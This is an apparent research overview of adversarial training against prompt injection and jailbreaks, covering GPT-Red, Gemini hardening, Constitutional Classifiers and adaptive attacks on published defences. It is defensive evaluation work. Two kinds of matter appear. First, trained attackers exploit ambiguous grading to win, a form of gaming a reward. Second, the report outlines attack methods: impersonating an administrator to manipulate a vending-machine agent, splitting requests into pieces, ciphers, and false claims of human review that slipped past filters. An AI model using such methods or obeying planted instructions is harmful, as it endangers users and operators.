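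| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

(In the full method, the text comes from a running average of recent versions of each model, which makes training steadier.)

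Letting the attacker learn halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but the judge and the averaging mattered much more. Training with a learning attacker and an unreliable judge could produce a worse defender than training with a fixed attacker and a better judge. The test attacks were fixed, so the results may understate the value of a learning attacker.

### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. By December 2025 it was using attackers trained with reinforcement learning to help find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the strongest attacker from this work. To build it, Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and gave it about as much further training as an OpenAI production model gets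 in reinforcement learning.

Most of the training scenarios are ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models to browse, write code or handle email. The program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plant text, and gives GPT-Red a goal such as leaking a key. GPT-Red works on the attack until it decides to stop or runs out of time. The program then inserts the final version, and the defender continues the task. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Training then updates the weights of both models.

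An attack earns nothing unless it passes validity checks. Programs and language models confirm, for example, that the planted text isn't too long and has the format the tool would return. In jailbreak scenarios, the checks also reject an attack that already contains the harmful material and only asks the defender to translate it, since the answer would add nothing dangerous.

Without such checks, the attacker would learn tricks that no outsider could use, and training the defender against them would be wasted. The checks still missed some tricks. In one scenario that banned special symbols, an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the grading program counted Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this.

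GPT-Red can also test its drafts. It saves an attack to a file and sends it to the defender through a tool, which returns what the defender did, sometimes with the probabilities of its words and comments from a judge. GPT-Red can also write programs that try many variations at once. In one test, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. The tool also helps attackers with no special training. For the same number of queries, a prompted model that revised its attacks after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

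The last part of the design addresses mode collapse. In early runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one demonstration, an early version trained against nine fixed models. Attacks it developed for one model often failed on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. When only the attackers learned, they became good at breaking the defenders they trained against, but they did worse against others and were more prone to mode collapse.

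### Comparing three attackers

To test self-play, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first was a prompted model that never learned. The second was also frozen but could use the query tool to refine its attacks. The third, the self-play attacker, learned alongside the defender. The researchers evaluated the defenders on direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

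This is the most direct evidence that an attacker should keep learning, but it has two limits. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the attacker is weaker than the defender, because the attacker started as an internal model without refusals and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. Also, most of the direct-injection tests that Wallace and colleagues describe use attacks from their own earlier attackers, several of which had learned through self-play, so the tests may favour a defender trained on similar attacks.

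The learning attacker kept improving. Later versions of the attacker broke nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier ones had, including defenders from much earlier in training, so the attacker was not just adapting to its current opponent. Its success rate against the current defender fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Simple attempts to override the rules came early, and more intricate attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning appeared only later, so stopping early would have trained the defender only on the simple attacks.

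### Hardening GPT-5.6

For developers with weaker attackers, the most important fact about GPT-Red is that it was built from GPT-5.5 and OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, the next model in the series. An attacker from one generation can therefore help train a defender from the next. But GPT-Red was only one generation behind and had a very large amount of specialised training, so its success is little evidence of what a small, cheap or merely prompted attacker could do for GPT-5.6.

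GPT-5.6 also trained against an attacker that had stopped learning. Wallace and colleagues first trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used it to write injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues ran one test that comes close to the question of whether training on weaker attacks helps a model resist stronger ones. They measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding with tools. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

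So training on weaker attacks gave real but far from complete protection against stronger ones. However, both halves came from the same attacker, and a weaker attack can use the same strategy as a stronger one with worse wording. A more capable attacker might use a strategy that appears in neither half. Some of the remaining failures may not be real failures, since Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score.

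Two other results show large improvements. In scenarios from the public injection competition, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models with full use of its query tool. Its average success rate per attempt fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, which ran without the extra safeguards it has in products. On attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered these attacks, which let OpenAI train against them. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so this training may not explain the entire rise, but resistance to such a specific attack is unlikely to have improved this much by accident.

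Even a success rate below 4% per attempt can give an attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker writes the user's message, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version.

GPT-Red or its predecessors wrote the training attacks and many of the tests. Of the six sets of direct injections that Wallace and colleagues used, five came from OpenAI's attackers and only one from outside, an online game in which people tried to steal each other's passwords. High scores on the five show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of attack that OpenAI's attackers find, but not whether it can resist kinds they never find.

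OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer by becoming less useful. It reports that the model lost no general ability and did not refuse more legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

### GPT-Red and human attacks

GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attacks. Much of this advantage came from being able to test and revise attacks. When Wallace and colleagues had ordinary GPT-5.5 write a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as people. With the query tool, it did considerably better, but not as well as GPT-Red.

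Training mattered most on difficult targets. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red used the same tools and made similar progress at first. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder tasks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

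Wallace and colleagues caution that these results don't mean GPT-Red is "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The competition's organisers had already chosen the scenarios and goals, so the comparison didn't test the ability to devise them.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the competition; the one recorded success was a grading mistake. The test replayed a fixed set of attacks, so nobody could adapt them to GPT-5.6's responses. It was also a fairly easy test, since the human attacks had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the much less robust GPT-5.1. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks, so its attempts are stronger evidence of GPT-5.6's resistance, even though they still sometimes succeeded.

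### Finding training methods on small models

Developers can also use weaker models to choose a training method. They can try hundreds of methods on a small model for the cost of one full run on a large one, which is useful if the best method still works at the larger size. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 test methods this way for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including giving in to jailbreaks and following injected instructions.

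Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared the results. They could not copy responses from Claude or any larger model, so most methods used the small model's own outputs. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

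A model that went from resisting 60% of attacks to 90% would thus have closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across several tests, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. The best methods closed 79% of the gap for prompt injection and 67% for jailbreaks, and they also helped on tests the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues had an agent work on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Similarly, a defender trained against one kind of attack may not resist another.

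Chen and colleagues then applied the winning methods to larger models and found that the improvements held. Compared with the models used in the search, the larger model was 4.7 times the size for power-seeking, but only twice the size for prompt injection (four billion parameters) and 1.8 times the size for jailbreaks (seven billion). Each larger model went through its own training, so it was the method that carried over.

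The methods also reduced ordinary ability. Scores for following detailed instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on half of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. A method failed the capability check only if its loss was too large to be chance, so with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could drop by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Anthropic's summary says the methods worked without degrading capabilities, and Chen and colleagues also describe general ability as preserved, but they explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse and does not certify that ability is unchanged.

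A method that works on small models can also fail on a production model. In an earlier study, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. Anthropic reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap in the original experiment. When the company tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which The Decoder describes as statistically insignificant.

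The newer study had more success with a large model. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model trained on those examples scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search had used the same kind of test to choose the best solution. The score also combines all ten problems, so it doesn't separately measure resistance to jailbreaks or injections.

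## Testing whether the defence lasts

GPT-5.6 resisted most of the attacks that OpenAI held back from its training, but GPT-Red had written those attacks too. To find out whether a defence will hold against other attackers, a developer has to test it on attacks that differ more and more from the training attacks. The table lists six such tests, roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What passing it shows | What could still break the defender |
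|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks from the same generator | The defender learned more than the exact wording of its training attacks | Strategies that the generator rarely or never uses |
| Unseen strategies | Its resistance extends to some other ways of attacking | The same strategies in more skilful hands |
| A stronger attacker | The training attacks were a fair substitute for those of a more capable model | Attacks developed by watching this defender respond |
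| An adaptive attacker with a large budget | That attacker needs more than the budget to find a working attack | Ideas that the attacker doesn't have |
| Paid experts | Skilled people with a reason to try could not break it in the time they had | More people, more time or better tools |
| Attacks found months later | The defence has outlasted some progress in attacking | Further progress |

A defence can look much stronger than it is when tested on unseen attacks from the generator that produced its training attacks, as happened with the defender trained on *Rainbow Teaming*'s attacks.

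Holding back a random fifth of the attacks hardly ever removes a whole strategy from the training set. If 20 attacks use the same strategy, there is a 99% chance that some will end up on each side of the split. To test the defence on unseen strategies, the developer has to sort the attacks by strategy first and then hold back every example of some strategies.

When testing a stronger attacker, the developer should change the attacking model but keep the number of attempts and the feedback the same. The adaptive test then removes those limits, so the attacker can see the defender's responses, learn how the defence works and train against it. Many published tests change all of these at once. This makes them demanding, but if the defence fails, the developer can't tell which change broke it.

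Before a model is released, nobody can test it on attacks that people will discover months later. The closest substitute is to keep a frozen copy of the model and attack it again whenever better methods appear.

A defence can withstand attacks designed to beat it and still fail against simpler ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried three attack methods against eight add-on defences for Google's Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks written against the undefended model worked better than attacks developed against the defence itself. The researchers suspect that these defences gave poor feedback to the search for new attacks but left the model vulnerable, as gradient masking did with image classifiers. A developer should therefore replay old attacks as well as search for new ones, and should check that the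 attacker can break an undefended copy of the same model.

### Cost to first break

Nearly every defence fails eventually, so it helps to measure how much effort a failure takes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did this early on, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, a harmless stand-in for catastrophic failures. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the contractors then wrote more with a tool that suggested word changes. The researchers trained the classifier on all three sets.

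Before this training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards, they took 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. On ordinary story continuations, every version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, so a test on ordinary data could not have shown the improvement.

The time needed to break a classifier depends on the attacker as well as the defender. Contractors with the tool broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes they had needed to break the untrained one without it, so the tool cancelled most of the gain from training. The contractors also tended to submit borderline injuries, while the researchers, who searched differently, found more blatant ones. Breaks that take equally long to find can differ greatly in how much harm they would do.

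If a test produces no breaks at all, it still gives a lower limit on the cost. Suppose breaks occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when

$$\lambda T=-\ln 0.05\approx 3$$

If attackers spend 300 hours without breaking the defence, that is good evidence that a successful attack takes at least 100 hours on average, but it doesn't show how much longer it might take. This lower bound applies only to attackers like those in the test.

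When an attack works on many people, developing it is the main expense. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an attacker could send the same text to any number of users.

### Old attacks and new searches

Replaying old attacks can give a misleading result, as it did when Google tested Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues used automated searches to find working injections, had a model write thousands more like them, and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and finish the user's task. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, with tools that had not appeared in the training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

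New searches against Gemini 2.5 did much better. The attacker had to steal a passport number from a conversation it could not see, using a single injection that would work in many conversations. The table shows how often the best injection from each search worked, with one attempt per conversation. One search never succeeded, and the others had each made between about 500 and 125,000 queries to develop their injections. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

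| Search method and tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP), email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Tree search (TAP), calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes and another criticises, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| One model writes and another criticises, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random text added to a plain request, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random text added to a plain request, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

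Training stopped almost all attacks that relied on random text, but it was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language. Tree search still succeeded against the calendar tool nearly every time, with no more queries than before, even though it had supplied some of the training attacks. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability offset some of the training's benefit, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better.

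*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. In their search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote injections for up to 800 queries per case. In their reinforcement-learning method, they gave an attacker the original paper's description of the defence, then trained it over 32 sessions of five attempts per case.

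The static column below is for AgentDojo's standard injection template. The filters, prompts and MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Static template | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
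| Protect AI | Filter trained on known attacks | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter trained on known attacks | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter trained on known attacks | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Model trained on generated injections | 5% | 96% |
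| StruQ | Model trained on generated injections | – | Every case tested |
| Circuit Breakers | Model trained on generated jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| RPO | Safety prompt optimised against generated jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a detector forget a secret | – | Every case tested |

Meta-SecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers are the most relevant because their developers trained the model itself on generated attacks. All three failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed or weak attacks, an approach that had also failed for image classifiers.

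Meta-SecAlign was slightly harder to attack than Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was built from. The search needed a median of 37 queries for its first success against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against Llama, but 37 is still a trivial number. Meta-SecAlign's original paper had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks.

These attackers were stronger than those used to train the defences, adapted to each defence and had far more attempts, so the results can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of adaptation. But PISmith's small attacker also broke Meta-SecAlign-8B, so an attacker doesn't need great general ability to defeat this kind of defence.

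Newer models resist static attacks much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tried six fixed disguises, such as encoding or splitting up the text, on each of its harmful requests. The disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Even if each success came on a different request, the six together broke at most 1.0% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. A tree search three rounds deep broke 8.5% and 5.0%. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed that it was.

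The attacker was an open model with 32 billion parameters and no safety training, far less capable than either target. A weak attacker can therefore find real failures in a strong model, although most of its attempts fail. Fable 5's rate was lower in large part because it answered less often. It replied to only 56% of the adversarial prompts in the tests used for comparison, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about 10% of the time against both models.

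A later version of the study added Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of requests. Rewriting the request once in persuasive terms, with no feedback from the target, succeeded on 7.6%, up from 0.4% for Fable 5. The study used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat the tests for every release, because a defence can weaken between versions.

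### People with a reason to try

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents protected by several of the 12 defences. Together, the contestants broke every challenge, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the contestants attempted.

The comparison favoured the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario but the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Running the search again from different starting points would probably have found many of the attacks it missed.

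Contestants' success rates per submission are a poor guide to which defences helped. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% worked with it. The higher rate may reflect repeated submissions of working attacks rather than a weaker agent. The scoring rewarded shorter attacks, so a contestant who found one that worked had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

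Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *IH-Challenge* by paying people to attack a model before and after adversarial training. The researchers trained the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, to follow its developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. The tasks were simple enough for a program to check, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in a certain format. A model without safety training wrote the training attacks and refined them against the current version of the defender. Its weights never changed, but its attacks became harder to resist as the defender it tested them on improved.

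The researchers then recruited 127 people with varied backgrounds to attack the model. For each combination of task and model, they put $30 per person into a pot, usually about $510, and split it among those who succeeded. This rewarded people for persisting with hard tasks and discouraged them from sharing their attacks.

The results count each person's work on each task separately. The fourth column shows what the success rate would be if all attempts were independent and succeeded at the reported rate per attempt.

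| Model | Average attempts per person and task | Success per attempt | Implied success per task | Measured success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52.4 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43.1 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

Before training, the formula gives 1 − 0.985^32.8, or about 39%, close to the measured 36.2%. After training, it overestimates success by more than rounding can explain. Guo and colleagues don't say exactly how they calculated the rate per attempt. The formula would give too high a figure if that rate includes repeated successes on a task the person had already broken, or if most successes came from a few easy tasks or skilled people.

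Dividing the attempts by the measured successes gives the average number of attempts per success, which doesn't depend on the missing definition. People needed about 91 attempts for each success before training and 448 afterwards, nearly five times as many. With the monitor, a second check by the same model, they needed about 607. The monitor's extra benefit is less certain, because the comparison is between about 31 successes without it and 19 with it.

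Even the trained model could be vulnerable to a group of attackers. About 14 people worked on each kind of task. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. A developer who expects many attackers should report how many tasks at least one person broke, as well as how often a typical person succeeded.

In automated tests, the same model's resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's static test of prompt injections. But Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against the finished model, using a version of GPT-5 with its refusals removed as the attacker's starting point. The attacker's success rate began low and kept climbing, though the monitor slowed the increase considerably.

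### Constitutional Classifiers over time

The longest public record of a defence trained on model-written data comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Claude generated the training data from a list of allowed and forbidden subjects. The company then translated the examples into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

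Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

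The company tested a more practical version on 10,000 model-written jailbreaks. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Many of the attacks were designed to evade the filters, but the set was fixed in advance.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a system guarded by these filters answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours. The system held out for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants received feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged, when in practice it could have responded to suspicious activity.

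The prototype's clean record is compatible with the public break. If universal jailbreaks take an average of 3,700 hours to find, testers would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The two tests used different systems and questions, but the calculation shows that a few thousand hours without a break can rule out little.

In September 2025, Anthropic described further weaknesses that government testers in the United States and Britain had found. Falsely stating that a person had already reviewed the material was enough to get past some early versions of the filters. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers. One automated system turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The testers had resources that most outsiders lack, including the filters' scores and design documents, and copies of the model without protection.

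Anthropic's own tests found two broad weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer as something harmless. The filters judged inputs and outputs separately, so they could miss a connection between the two. Some of these attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Its score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%, though other attacks lowered it less.

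*Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* describes the redesign. A filter now reads the answer together with the request that produced it, which cut successful human attacks by more than half. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes much less computation than the filter, screens every conversation first and passes suspicious ones to the filter. According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original, and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

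In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that this was the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities for any of its designs. Finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement, because at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Later in 2026, Anvil found three universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters for biological weapons.

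### Attack methods that improve after release

Anthropic could redesign its filters as new attacks appeared, but a developer who has released a model's weights can't recall every copy. Attackers with the weights can also study the model without query limits or the risk of losing an account.

*Claudini (2026)* tested Meta-SecAlign-70B under these conditions. The researchers gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack algorithms and asked it to invent better ones. The agent wrote each new algorithm as a program, tested it and used the results to design the next. It developed the algorithms on three much smaller, unrelated models, which it tried to force to produce random strings of text.

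The best algorithm then attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B on 50 instructions that the agent had not seen and succeeded every time. The best earlier algorithm succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning. The attack needed direct access to the model's weights and only forced the model to output a single harmless word, so the result doesn't measure the risk to a closed email agent. But it suggests that a developer can't rely for long on the weaknesses of today's search algorithms.

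The agent relied heavily on earlier human research. Most of its improvements came from combining and adjusting known methods, and it did much worse when it started with only one of them. *Claudini* argues that developers should treat this kind of automated research as the minimum test of a defence. For a developer who already has the weights, such research is a practical way to approximate attacks that people might otherwise discover months later.

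### When a test fails

The developer should first read the successful attacks to check that they are real, since the judge may have made a mistake or the attacker may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. The developer should then train the defender on many variations of each real attack, because training on only the exact wording would leave it open to the next variation. *Rapid Response* offers a quick way to start, by generating many similar attacks from a few examples.

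The kind of test that failed suggests what to change:

- If unseen attacks from the same generator still work, the training itself needs attention. There may be too few examples, or the judge may be rewarding the wrong responses.
- If only unseen strategies work, the developer needs a more varied attacker or ideas from people.
- If an adaptive attacker succeeds where replayed attacks fail, the attacker should keep searching for new attacks while the defender trains.

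Some failures call for a change in design. Anthropic's original filters could not reliably connect a disguised answer to the request behind it, and training them on more examples would not have fixed this because a filter did not receive all the text it needed.

Adding other defences to adversarial training can also help. Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the retrieved material that told Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut the success rate of adaptive tree search from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning rather than the adversarial training. The warning would also hinder users who wanted the agent to share such information with someone they trust.

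A developer can't assume that adding safeguards to a trained model will always make it more robust. Guo and colleagues found that several simple safeguards made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of ordinary ability. On the trained model, the same safeguards reduced ordinary ability more for each small gain in robustness, and some made the model less robust. The complete system therefore needs its own adaptive test.

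After any repair, the attacks that exposed the problem are part of the training data, so the developer needs new, unseen attacks for the next test. The developer also needs to repeat the earlier tests, in case the repair has reopened an old weakness, and to check ordinary tasks, in case it has made the model refuse harmless requests.

If new attacks keep getting through, the developer can limit what a successful attack can do. For example, an agent can plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. An email agent built this way could summarise an inbox without being able to forward it, but could not handle tasks where the next step depends on what an email says.
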